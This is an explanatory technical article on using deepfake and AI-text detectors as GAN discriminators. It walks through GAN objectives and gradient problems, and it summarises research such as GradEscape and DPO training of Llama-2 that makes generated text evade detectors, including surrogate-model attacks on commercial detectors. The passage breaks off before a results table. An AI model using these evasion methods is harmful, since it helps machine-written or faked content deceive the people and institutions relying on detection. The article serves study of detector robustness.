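# Using a detector as a GAN discriminator: how a detector of fakes becomes a training objective for a generator

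## The claim, its premises and what "perfect" means

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of machine-learning models trained against each other. One model, the *generator*, produces images, text or other content. The other, the *discriminator*, receives a mix of real items and the generator's output and estimates how likely each item is to be real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

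A *detector* is a classifier that judges whether content is real or generated. People want detectors for deepfakes (synthetic video, images or audio that pass for recordings of real people) and for machine-written text. Since a detector does the same job as a discriminator, anyone who has one could use it as the discriminator and train a generator to produce content the detector rates as real. People conclude from this that detection undermines itself, and that a perfect detector would undermine it most because it would give a forger the best possible training signal.

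An early public statement of the idea appeared in MIT Technology Review in May 2018. Knight's *The US Military is Funding an Effort to Catch Deepfakes* (2018) reported that the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had planned a contest for that summer. Forensics experts would make the most convincing fakes they could and build tools to catch them. David Gunning, the DARPA manager in charge, said that if somebody gave a GAN every known detection technique, in theory "it could pass all of those techniques". He added, "We don't know if there's a limit."

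Martin Heller made the claim more confidently in InfoWorld in September 2020. Facebook had promised a deepfake detector but planned to keep the source code closed. Heller explained that if such a tool were open-sourced, developers of deepfake software could use it as the discriminator in a GAN "to guarantee that the fake will pass that detector" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Are Deepfakes Too Deep for Us?*, 2020).

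Gunning was talking about all known techniques at once, and he hedged, while Heller spoke of a guarantee but was talking about a single detector that the forger has full access to. Neither mentioned a perfect detector, so the popular version claims more than either of them did. According to Futurism, Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist whom Knight also interviewed, told the CBC that "the adversary will always win," but that a compelling fake will take more time, effort, skill and risk if the forensics side succeeds.

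### Scores, thresholds and verdicts

A detector returns a *score*. Here, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper, the score is the probability the detector assigns to an input being real, so a forger wants it high. The operator picks a *threshold* and passes any input that scores above it. The decision to pass or reject an input is the *verdict*.

Suppose a detector gives four real photographs the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and four generated ones 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector makes two errors, because it rejects the real photograph at 0.40 and accepts the fake at 0.70. With the threshold at 0.75, it rejects that fake but also rejects two real photographs.

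Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to grade a detector without committing to a threshold. It equals the chance that a random real item scores higher than a random generated one. The eight photographs form sixteen real-and-fake pairs, and the real one scores higher in fourteen of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. A value of 1 means a flawless ranking and 0.5 means guessing. If somebody trains a generator to raise its fakes' scores, the fakes may score higher than real photographs, and the AUROC then drops below 0.5.

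Public detectors often give users less information than the score. The text classifier that OpenAI released in 2023 showed one of five labels, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI launches new tool to detect AI-generated text*. It was far from perfect, catching 26% of the AI-written texts in a "challenge set" of English texts and wrongly flagging 9% of the human-written ones, according to OpenAI's results reprinted in beSpacific's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*. Both figures depend on the threshold OpenAI chose for flagging a text. OpenAI withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to a notice copied into *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, a thread on the company's community forum.

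### How GAN training alternates

GAN training alternates between the discriminator and the generator, as Google's introductory page *GAN Training* describes. In the discriminator's turn, the training algorithm freezes the generator, draws a batch of real items and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's parameters so that the real items score higher and the generated ones lower. In the generator's turn, the algorithm freezes the discriminator. The generator turns random noise into new samples, the discriminator scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters so that the next samples will score higher. The two turns then repeat.

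The turns can be very short. Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once for each generator update. Training it to completion every time would have taken too much computation and, on a finite data set, made it fit the particular examples too closely. The lecture notes *Learning Process* point out that the discriminator's performance gets worse as the generator improves. Goodfellow and colleagues analyse the ideal case, in which the models have unlimited capacity. There, the generator ends up reproducing the distribution of the real data, and the discriminator gives every item a score of 1/2.

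A forger who downloads a finished detector and trains against it runs only half of this cycle. The generator keeps training, but the detector's parameters never change, which makes it a *fixed detector*. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training a GAN's generator too much without updating the discriminator can make the generator collapse onto a few outputs. Their proof that the generator converges on the real data also assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Heller's "discriminator in a GAN" is therefore a loose description, because the forger leaves out the discriminator retraining that keeps pushing a GAN's output towards real data.

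The argument applies to any generator with trainable parameters, including a language model, and not just to the generator in a GAN.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whoever trains the generator can query the detector.
2. The answers show which changes to the output raise the score.
3. The generator can reach outputs that pass and still serve their purpose.
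4. The detector stays fixed while the generator trains.

Therefore training yields a generator that passes the detector.

An early deepfake detector illustrates all four premises. In June 2018, researchers found that people in deepfake videos blinked too seldom or not at all, because the makers had trained their systems on footage without closed eyes. A simple algorithm could detect this, but it did not stay useful for long. *Deepfake detection algorithms will never be enough* (2019) quotes another team of researchers, who later wrote, "The next generation of synthesis techniques incorporated blinking into their systems." The forgers could read about the method (premise 1), learn from the description what to change (premise 2), and add blinking without making the fakes worse (premise 3), while the published rule stayed the same (premise 4).

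This is decent evidence for the conclusion but weak evidence for the mechanism, because as far as the published account goes, nobody trained a generator on the blink detector's scores. Developers learned of a flaw and fixed it, and as FedScoop noted, the fix could be as simple as adding pictures of people blinking to the training data. This doesn't show whether an automatic procedure can find such fixes from the scores alone, when no human understands what the detector responds to.

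Each premise can fail. Secrecy can undermine premise 1. Siwei Lyu, who developed the blink detector, told MIT Technology Review that his team had a better method and that he would keep it secret for a while to preserve "a little advantage over the forgers". Facebook kept its source code closed for the same reason.

Premise 2 fails if the detector's answers don't indicate how to improve the fakes. If a detector returns 0.00 for every fake the generator can currently make, good or bad, the forger could query it a million times and learn only that nothing has worked yet.

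Premise 3 contains two conditions, and people tend to notice only the one about passing the detector. The output must pass and still show the intended content. A patch of coloured noise that scores 0.99 is useless to somebody who wants a video of a politician taking a bribe. The generator must also be able to reach such an output with a feasible amount of training.

Premise 4 depends on the defender. Shehzeen Hussain, then a doctoral student in computer engineering at UC San Diego, told Digital Trends that developers need to update detection methods regularly and train them on upcoming synthesis techniques. If a defender does this, the forger's target keeps changing, and the arrangement comes closer to a real GAN.

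The conclusion also applies only to the detector that the forger trained against, which Heller specifies by writing "that detector". It does not imply that the fakes look more real to a human viewer. The premises never use the word "perfect". A detector's accuracy matters only in premise 3, because the fewer false passes a detector allows, the fewer useful fakes there are to find. The popular version is odd because if a perfect detector allows no false passes, it is unclear what the generator is supposed to learn to produce.

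### Three meanings of "perfect"

The answer depends on which errors a perfect detector avoids. A detector is *currently perfect* here if it makes no errors on real content or on the present generator's output. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) defines this kind of discriminator exactly, as one that returns 1 for everything the real distribution can produce and 0 for everything the generator can produce. The definition does not constrain the discriminator's output on inputs that neither source produces.

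Detectors of this kind can take surprisingly little training. Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a GAN made of convolutional networks for images, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. Each time, they then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy went to 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose samples they judged "remarkably good".

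A detector that is perfect against one generator can fail once that generator is retrained. Suppose a generator's faces never blink, and a detector gives 1 to any video with a blink and 0 to the rest. If every real video in the test contains a blink, the detector makes no errors and has an AUROC of 1. If the forger then retrains the generator on footage of closed eyes and every fake blinks, every video, real or fake, scores 1. The unchanged detector now has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

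A detector can fail on unfamiliar fakes even when they were not made to beat it. *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (2022) describes a project that used an ensemble of GAN discriminators to detect deepfake videos. Accuracy was low on data sets not used in training, and the researchers concluded that a GAN discriminator was not viable for the task.

A second meaning is statistical. Call a detector *optimal* if no other detector has a lower error rate on a given pair of distributions, one real and one generated. Goodfellow and colleagues show that for any frozen generator there is a best discriminator, and its score has a simple reading. Mix real and generated items in equal numbers, pick out all items of one kind, and the best score for that kind is the fraction of them that are real. Suppose there are only three kinds of sentence:

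| Kind of sentence | Share of real text | Share of generated text | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 0.75 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0.50 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.17 |

The best policy is to pass A and flag C. 30% of the verdicts are wrong whether B is passed or flagged, and no detector that works from the kind of sentence alone can do better. If the two columns of shares are identical, the optimal detector returns 0.50 for everything and does no better than chance.

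Even an optimal detector is optimal only for the current generator. If the forger trains the generator against the scores in the table, with the detector fixed, until it writes only sentences of kind A, all of its output scores 0.75 and passes. The AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.30, which is worse than guessing. But the generator has not become more like a human writer, because human writers also produce B and C. A new detector fitted to the changed generator would flag A, pass B and C, and err on 30% of the items, the same rate as before.

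Finally, a detector is *infallible* if it makes no errors on any possible input, whatever its source. Of the three properties, only this one still holds when the generator changes, because its definition already covers every output a future generator could produce. The popular argument seems to require a detector that is perfect in this sense. A generator can get past an infallible detector only with outputs that the detector is right to pass. Whether any such outputs exist depends on what the detector is for.

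### Detecting a property and detecting an origin

Some detectors test for a property of the content. Is this sentence grammatical? Consider "The dogs barks at the postman." An infallible grammar detector fails it. A generator that trains against this detector may arrive at "The dogs bark at the postman", which passes, and which is grammatical. The training has worked and the detector has made no mistake. Passing an infallible property detector *means* having the property, so there is nothing self-defeating here at all. The detector is a good teacher and remains a good examiner. (It teaches only what it tests: "The postman barks at the dogs" passes as well.)

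Detectors of generated content, by contrast, are supposed to establish where the content came from, and no amount of training can change its origin. As *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) observes, the theoretical difference between human text and the output of a large language model (LLM) is how the text came about. A child might write the corrected sentence, "The dogs bark at the postman", in a school exercise, and a language model might produce the same words in reply to a prompt. A detector that receives only the words has the same input both times, so it is wrong about the model's copy if it returns "real" and wrong about the child's if it returns "generated".

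So no detector can infallibly identify the origin of content that both sources produce if it sees only the content. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* gives a starker example, a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers. Nobody can tell whether a human or an AI wrote it, because the correct list is always the same. Length alone does not help there, though it usually helps with ordinary prose. Two writers seldom produce the same thousand words, and OpenAI called its classifier very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters. A short example cannot settle how much the overlap between human and machine output limits every detector, because that is a quantitative question.

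The question of whether a text is LLM-generated also doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* notes that most definitions are broad and include paraphrases and translations as well as long texts generated from short prompts. If someone writes an essay in Polish and a model translates it into English, the ideas come from the person but the English words come from the model. Before a detector could classify such an essay infallibly, someone would have to decide whether the origin of the ideas or of the words counts.

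Working detectors of origin measure properties that happen to correlate with origin, such as a missing blink. The blink detector always measured blinking correctly, even on the fakes that passed. It failed because the link between not blinking and being synthetic held only for the generators of 2018, and anyone who could retrain a generator could break it.

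## How a detector's gradient trains a generator

Premise 2 requires the detector's answers to show which changes would raise the score. A forger who has the detector's parameters, perhaps because the developer published the model, can calculate this directly. For every pixel of a fake image, the forger calculates how fast the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. The list of these rates is the *gradient* of the score. GAN training depends on the same gradient, and GAN theory covers both when it helps a generator and when it vanishes.

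### The GAN objective

Goodfellow and colleagues write the contest between a discriminator $D$ and a generator $G$ as a single formula, the *value function*:

$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

$D(x)$ is the discriminator's score for item $x$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over real items in the left term and generated items in the right, and log is the natural logarithm. $V$ reaches its maximum of 0 when the discriminator gives 1 to every real item and 0 to every generated one. If it gives 1/2 to everything, $V$ is −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it.

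With the generator frozen, we can find the best score for each item separately. An item $x$ contributes $p_{\text{real}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the value function. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

For kind A in the earlier table of sentences, this gives 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

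Substituting $D^*$ into the value function gives $V = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}$, where JSD is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between real and generated content. Let $m$ be an equal mixture of the two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of either distribution $p$ from $m$ is the average of $\log(p(x)/m(x))$ over items drawn from $p$, and the JSD is the mean of the two KL divergences. It is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, as *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes. For the three kinds of sentence, it is about 0.125.

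So a generator that lowers $V$ against an optimal discriminator also lowers the JSD. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) restricts this result to "the idealised setting where the discriminator is optimal". If a fixed detector is optimal for the forger's current generator, the result covers only the first small update. If somebody else trained the detector on other generators' output, the result doesn't cover even that update.

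### From the score to the generator's parameters

The gradient of the score tells the forger how to change one particular image. To improve the generator, the forger needs to know how to change its parameters. Write $x = G(z)$ for the image that the generator makes from random noise $z$, and let $\theta$ be one of the parameters. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i} \cdot \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta}$$

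where $x_i$ is the $i$-th pixel. The detector supplies the left-hand factor and the generator supplies the right-hand one. Suppose that raising $\theta$ by one unit brightens one pixel by 2 and darkens another by 1, and that the score rises by 0.03 per unit of brightness in the brightened pixel and by 0.01 in the darkened one. The score then rises by 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05 per unit of $\theta$. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, does this for millions of parameters in one pass, working backwards through the detector and then through the generator.

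Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the generator's objective never refers to the real data directly, so everything the generator learns about real content comes through the discriminator. A forger with a finished detector can therefore train a generator without owning any real photographs. The tutorial compares the process to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output and receives a reward, except that here the training algorithm also gets the reward's gradient. For a 64 × 64 colour image, which consists of 12,288 numbers, the gradient provides one slope for each number in addition to the image's score.

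### Two losses for the generator

A *loss* is a quantity that training minimizes. Only the term $\log(1-D)$ in the value function depends on the generator, so it is the obvious choice for the generator's loss. It works badly when the detector reliably tells fakes from real data, and a one-dimensional example shows why.

Suppose the content is a single number $x$ and the detector is logistic, $D(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, so high numbers score near 1 and low ones near 0. The generator's only parameter is the number it outputs. That number is currently −10, which gets a score of 0.000045.

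| Output $x$ | Score $D(x)$ | Slope of $\log(1-D)$ | Slope of $-\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 | −0.99995 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.99995 | −0.000045 |

Both slopes are negative everywhere, so minimizing either loss pushes $x$ upwards. With a step size of 0.1, the generator takes about 220,000 steps to raise $x$ from −10 to 0 using $\log(1-D)$, and about 110 using $-\log D$.

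A bigger step size can make up for a small gradient when the generator has one output, but not when it has a batch. On $\log(1-D)$, the slope for an output at 0 is 11,000 times as steep as for an output at −10, so a step size big enough to move the output at −10 by 0.1 would move the one at 0 past 1,000.

Goodfellow and colleagues recommend that the generator minimize $-\log D$ instead of $\log(1-D)$. Early in training the fakes are poor, so the discriminator rejects them with high confidence and $\log(1-D)$ goes flat. The two losses have the same fixed point, but $-\log D$ has a much stronger gradient at the start. It is also the ordinary classifier loss with the fakes labelled "real". The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes the choice as a heuristic, meant to give a strong gradient to whichever model is losing.

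### A perfect and fully confident detector has no slope

In the logistic example, the score has a nonzero slope everywhere, and $-\log D$ only has to magnify it. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator can have zero slope. I think this is the most serious objection to premise 2 when the forger has full access.

Suppose real and generated content occupy two separate, bounded regions with a gap of width $\delta$ between them. If we extend each region outwards by $\delta/3$, the two still don't touch, so a discriminator can score exactly 1 on the extended real region and exactly 0 on the extended generated region, with a smooth change in between. This discriminator makes no errors and maximises the value function. But every fake is surrounded by images that also score exactly 0, so the score's gradient there is zero, and by the chain rule the generator's gradient is zero too.

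The regions don't have to be separate. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 colour image can reach only a thin sheet, of at most 100 dimensions, in the 12,288-dimensional space of all such images. Arjovsky and Bottou argue that real images are concentrated on a thin sheet as well. The two sheets may cross, like two curves on a page, but a point drawn at random from one curve has zero probability of landing on the crossing. The overlap would matter only if the curves coincided along a whole stretch, and an arbitrarily small random shift would undo that. So here too there is a perfect discriminator whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. The JSD stays at log 2 however close together the sheets lie, even if the fakes look very good.

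For a detector of this kind, the popular argument gets things backwards: it gives a forger the worst possible training signal.

The theorem shows only that such a discriminator *exists*, and many perfect detectors are different. In the logistic example, if all the real items are at 10 and all the fakes are at −10, every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 is correct and the AUROC is 1, yet $-\log D$ has a slope of about 1 at every fake. The gradient vanishes when the discriminator is completely confident, but correct verdicts alone don't determine the gradient, because it depends on how the score changes around each fake.

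Under the original loss, the generator's gradient becomes very small even when the detector is only nearly certain. If a detector's scores and slopes together differ from those of the flat discriminator by less than $\varepsilon$, the gradient of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the generator's parameters is smaller than $M\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $M$ measures how strongly the output responds to the parameters. Arjovsky and Bottou checked this in their DCGAN experiment by freezing each generator, training a new discriminator against it, and measuring the gradient the generator would have received. That gradient fell by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps.

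*Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (Sinn and Rawat, 2017) offers a simpler explanation. Training uses a finite sample, and if pixel values are continuous, practically no generated image in the sample exactly equals a real one. A discriminator with unlimited capacity can therefore memorise the sample, returning 1 for every real image and 0 for every generated one, while its values everywhere else are arbitrary. Sinn and Rawat add that limiting the network's capacity or stopping training short of the optimum may avoid the problem. Published detectors normally have limited capacity and are not trained to the optimum, so I expect most of them to have usable slopes.

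The loss $-\log D$ does not help the generator when the detector is truly flat. The size of its slope is the slope of the score divided by the score. At $x = -10$ in the logistic example, both numbers are about 0.000045, so their ratio is close to 1. But if the true score and the true slope are both 0, a trained network's values for them are only approximation error, and dividing one small error by another can give a number of any size and either sign. Arjovsky and Bottou model the errors as independent Gaussian noise and find that each component of the update then follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, which has infinite variance. Capping the large updates leaves an average of zero, so the generator still gets no guidance.

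They concede that independence is too strong an assumption and support the result with measurements. As the new discriminators improved, the gradients of $-\log D$ grew and became noisier, except against the generator that had already converged. The resulting updates made the samples markedly worse. Even with a noiseless optimal discriminator, the gradient of this loss lowers the KL divergence of generated from real content but raises the JSD, which pushes the two distributions apart.

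### Getting a slope back

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* argues that a discriminator should be as strong as possible, because only an optimal one correctly estimates the ratio of real to generated content. If the gradient vanishes, the tutorial recommends changing the loss rather than weakening the discriminator. Arjovsky and Bottou's results show that $-\log D$ doesn't always solve this problem, but there are other losses. A forger needs to know whether they work with a detector that somebody else has trained and frozen.

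A neural detector usually computes an unbounded number, the **raw score**, and then converts it to a probability $D$ with the logistic function. The raw score equals $\log(D/(1-D))$. In the one-dimensional example it is $x$, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. A forger who has the detector's parameters can remove the final conversion and train on the raw score, leaving the rest of the detector unchanged. Rounding is another reason to do this. At $x = -120$ the probability is smaller than any positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so the computer stores 0, while the raw score is still −120.

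Training on the raw score has some theoretical support. For an optimal discriminator, the raw score is the logarithm of $p_{\text{real}}/p_{\text{gen}}$, and a step in Arjovsky and Bottou's proof shows that raising it lowers the KL divergence of generated from real content, without the unwanted JSD term. That result assumes the two distributions overlap. Where they don't, the true log-ratio at a fake is minus infinity, and the network's finite score reflects its architecture and training, so following its slope may not move the fakes towards real content. If the raw score is also flat around the fakes, removing the squashing step doesn't help.

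Arjovsky and Bottou propose adding random noise to all the discriminator's inputs, real and generated. The noise thickens the thin sheets on which the two kinds of data lie until they overlap, so no discriminator can separate them perfectly. The gradient of the optimal discriminator for the noisy data moves fakes towards nearby real items. But this is a different discriminator, which must be trained on noisy inputs. Sinn and Rawat derive its form and show that it compares how many real and generated samples lie near each point. Adding noise to the data only once, before training, doesn't produce this discriminator, because a discriminator can memorise the noisy copies as easily as the originals.

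A forger with a fixed detector can do only half of this, by adding noise to the fakes before scoring them and averaging the gradients. Take a detector that returns 0 below −1, returns 1 above 1 and rises evenly in between. A fake at −10 gets no gradient because the detector is flat there. With noise of standard deviation 5, about 2% of the noisy copies land on the rising part, and the average slope over all the copies is about 0.01. With a standard deviation of 1, practically none do. The noise must therefore be strong enough to move some copies onto the rising part, and for images that may require scoring pictures so noisy that the detector's responses to them mean little.

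**Critics with bounded slope.** *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaces the JSD with the *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, which is the least work (mass times distance) needed to reshape one distribution, pictured as a pile of earth, into the other. If the real data lie on a vertical line and the generated data on a parallel line shifted sideways by $\theta$, the JSD is log 2 for every $\theta$ except 0, where it is 0, so its gradient doesn't show which way to move the generated data. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other.

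To estimate this distance, training replaces the discriminator with a *critic*, which returns an unbounded number instead of a probability. Training widens the difference between the critic's average on real items and its average on fakes, while keeping its slope within a fixed limit, say 1. With real items at 10 and fakes at −10, the largest possible difference is 20, which the critic reaches only by rising at full slope from −10 to 10. A flat region around the fakes would reduce the difference, because the critic can't exceed the slope limit elsewhere to make up for it. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained both kinds of model to separate two Gaussian distributions, the ordinary discriminator went flat and the critic converged to a straight line. They conclude that one can and should train the critic to its optimum, because this makes the gradient more reliable.

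They enforced the limit by clipping the critic's parameters to a narrow range after every update, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to do it. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) instead add a penalty to the critic's loss when its gradient's length differs from 1 at random points between real and generated items. They trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small images with both this method and the standard GAN objective. They counted a run as a success if its Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 5.0, 147 architectures succeeded only with the penalty, 42 with both methods, 11 with neither, and none with only the standard objective.

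Clipping and the gradient penalty work only while the critic is being trained, so neither can give a useful gradient to a frozen detector whose output is flat. A forger could train a new critic on real photographs and would probably get a better generator, but that is ordinary GAN training and doesn't use the detector.

### Why text is harder

With text, the problem moves to the generator's half of the chain rule. A language model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and then picks one. Say it gives 0.70 to "big" and 0.30 to "large" and always picks the likelier token. If a small parameter change turns 0.70 into 0.69, the output is still "big" and the detector's score stays the same. The score changes only when the two probabilities cross, and then it jumps. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because the output is still either "big" or "large",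 and backpropagation can't pass a gradient through that discrete choice.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* lists three ways around this: REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that works from scores; a smooth approximation to the random choice of a token; and a generator that outputs continuous values, which a later step decodes into words. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a GAN to write 32-character snippets of text without the discrete sampling step.

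*GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with an already trained detector. Its generator is a rewriter, a language model that takes AI-written text and returns an altered version. A neural text detector first looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers, in a table. GradEscape replaces this lookup with an average of all the embeddings in the table, weighted by the rewriter's probabilities. If "big" has the embedding (1, 0) and probability 0.70, and "large" has the embedding (0, 1) and probability 0.30, the detector receives (0.70, 0.30). When the probabilities shift to 0.69 and 0.31, the detector's input becomes (0.69, 0.31), so the gradient can pass through to the rewriter.

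Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses while the detector stays frozen:

- a classification loss, which is $-\log D$ again, with "human" in the place of "real";
- a label loss, which penalises departures from the original wording;
- a semantic loss, which penalises changes in meaning, as measured by the distance between numerical summaries of the two texts that a separate language model computes.

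The last two losses address premise 3. The rewriter needs only AI-written texts for training, 9,000 per data set in the main experiments.

The averaging works only if the rewriter and the detector split text into the same tokens. Meng and colleagues found no ready-made rewriter that matched detectors built on BERT, an older language model with its own way of splitting words. They built one from BERT's parameters and first trained it to repeat its input.

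Before the attack, the detectors in these experiments missed fewer than 2% of the AI-written test texts, and one was 99.5% accurate on HC3, a question-answering data set. Their gradients were still usable. At a similar degree of rewriting, GradEscape, with 139 million parameters, got more texts past the detectors than the four earlier methods in the comparison, including DIPPER, a general paraphraser with 11 billion. Two cruder word-swapping methods sometimes got more texts through, but they left the text hard to read. DIPPER got more than 80% of texts through on one data set of news articles and fewer than 40% on the others. This is good evidence that a detector's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its gradient can train a generator.

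Meng and colleagues also attacked two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr, whose parameters they didn't have. They queried each with 2,000 texts per data set, trained a surrogate detector on the results, and used the surrogate's gradient. The queries to Sapling cost about $10 per data set, and Scribbr had a free demo.

| Detector and data set | AI texts passed, before | AI texts passed, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
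|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapling, HC3 | 0% | 44.8% | 9.2 | 25.7 |
| Sapling, GPTWiki | 2.6% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 27.7 |
| Scribbr, HC3 | 1.8% | 78.5% | 9.2 | 19.7 |
| Scribbr, GPA | 0.8% | 65.8% | 13.7 | 28.5 |

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, at least doubled in every case. The rewritten texts kept most of their wording and meaning, but passing the detector made them read less smoothly. Scribbr has since switched to stronger detectors.

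Meng and colleagues tried to defend a detector by retraining it on GradEscape's output. On the news data set, retraining on 200 examples cut the share of texts that passed to 11%, but a second GradEscape rewriter, which differed from the first only through randomness in training, raised it back to 71.2%. They had more success with a detector that has another language model paraphrase every text before judging it. This held the success rates of most attacks below 20% on the news articles and below 10% elsewhere, although GradEscape exceeded 10% on GPA. On the news articles, however, the detector wrongly flagged 64% of human-written texts, up from 15%.

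Meng and colleagues argue that the paraphrasing step also protects a detector whose parameters are public. The paraphraser and the detector can use different tokens, in which case the averaging trick can't carry a gradient from one to the other. But anyone who can submit texts to the detector still gets its scores.

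## Training against a detector that returns only a score or a verdict

A forger can use a detector's scores to compare texts, though a single score for a whole text doesn't show which words to change. Because the generator samples at random, it can produce as many different texts as the forger wants to submit.

### From selection to training

The simplest use of a score involves no training. The forger asks the generator for $n$ outputs, scores them and keeps the best. If each output passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a pass rate of 5%, that chance is 64% for 20 outputs and 95% for 60. The generator does not change, so the next fake takes just as many queries.

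Reinforcement learning needs to query the detector only during training. One common version samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes an *advantage* for each. The advantage is the output's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the average is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.15, and the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The algorithm then adjusts the generator's parameters to make the fourth output more likely and the other three less likely. This adjustment uses the gradient of the generator's own probabilities, which the forger can compute. The detector supplies only the four scores, and no gradient has to pass back through the choice of a token.

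If the score is the only reward, the generator may drift towards any odd text that the detector happens to rate highly. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the generator in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The generator that maximises this objective multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose only three outputs are possible:

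| Output | Score | Original probability | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine prose | 0.10 | 90% | 76.8% | 0.01% |
| Less typical but readable prose | 0.60 | 9.99% | 23.2% | 29.0% |
| Nonsense | 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 70.9% |

Under the stronger penalty, training shifts probability mostly to readable prose that scores well. Nonsense becomes the most likely output under the weaker penalty, although the original generator produced it once in ten thousand tries.

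### Preference pairs ranked by the detector

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, tried using detector scores directly as rewards and found that this worked much worse than *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues had proposed DPO in 2023 as a simpler way to optimise the same KL-penalised objective. It learns from pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. Usually people supply the preferences, but here the detector did. For each prompt, the generator wrote two continuations, and the one with the higher "human" score became the preferred output $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. DPO then minimises

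$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred text while halving that of the other, the loss falls to 0.41. The size of the score difference plays no role, so a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50 counts as much as one scored 0.99 and 0.01.

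Nicks and colleagues compare the procedure to a single round of generator improvement in a GAN. Their main generator was Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Given the first eight tokens of a web page, it wrote about 120 more. They trained it on up to 30,000 pairs per detector. The models and detectors date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers don't measure today's products.

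Training the generator for less than a day against RoBERTa-large, a classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63. The generator's perplexity, which here measures how poorly it predicts human-written web pages, rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. This suggests that the generator lost little general ability.

Nicks and colleagues repeated this with five other open detectors. RoBERTa-base is a smaller classifier of the same kind. The log-probability and log-rank detectors flag text whose words are predictable to a language model. DetectGPT and DetectLLM reword a text slightly and flag it if the rewording makes it much less predictable. These last four used Llama-2 itself to measure predictability, which favours the defender. For each detector, they trained three generators with different penalties and, of those whose perplexity rose by no more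 than 1, kept the one that best evaded the detector. Each row below shows one generator, and each column named after a detector gives that detector's AUROC.

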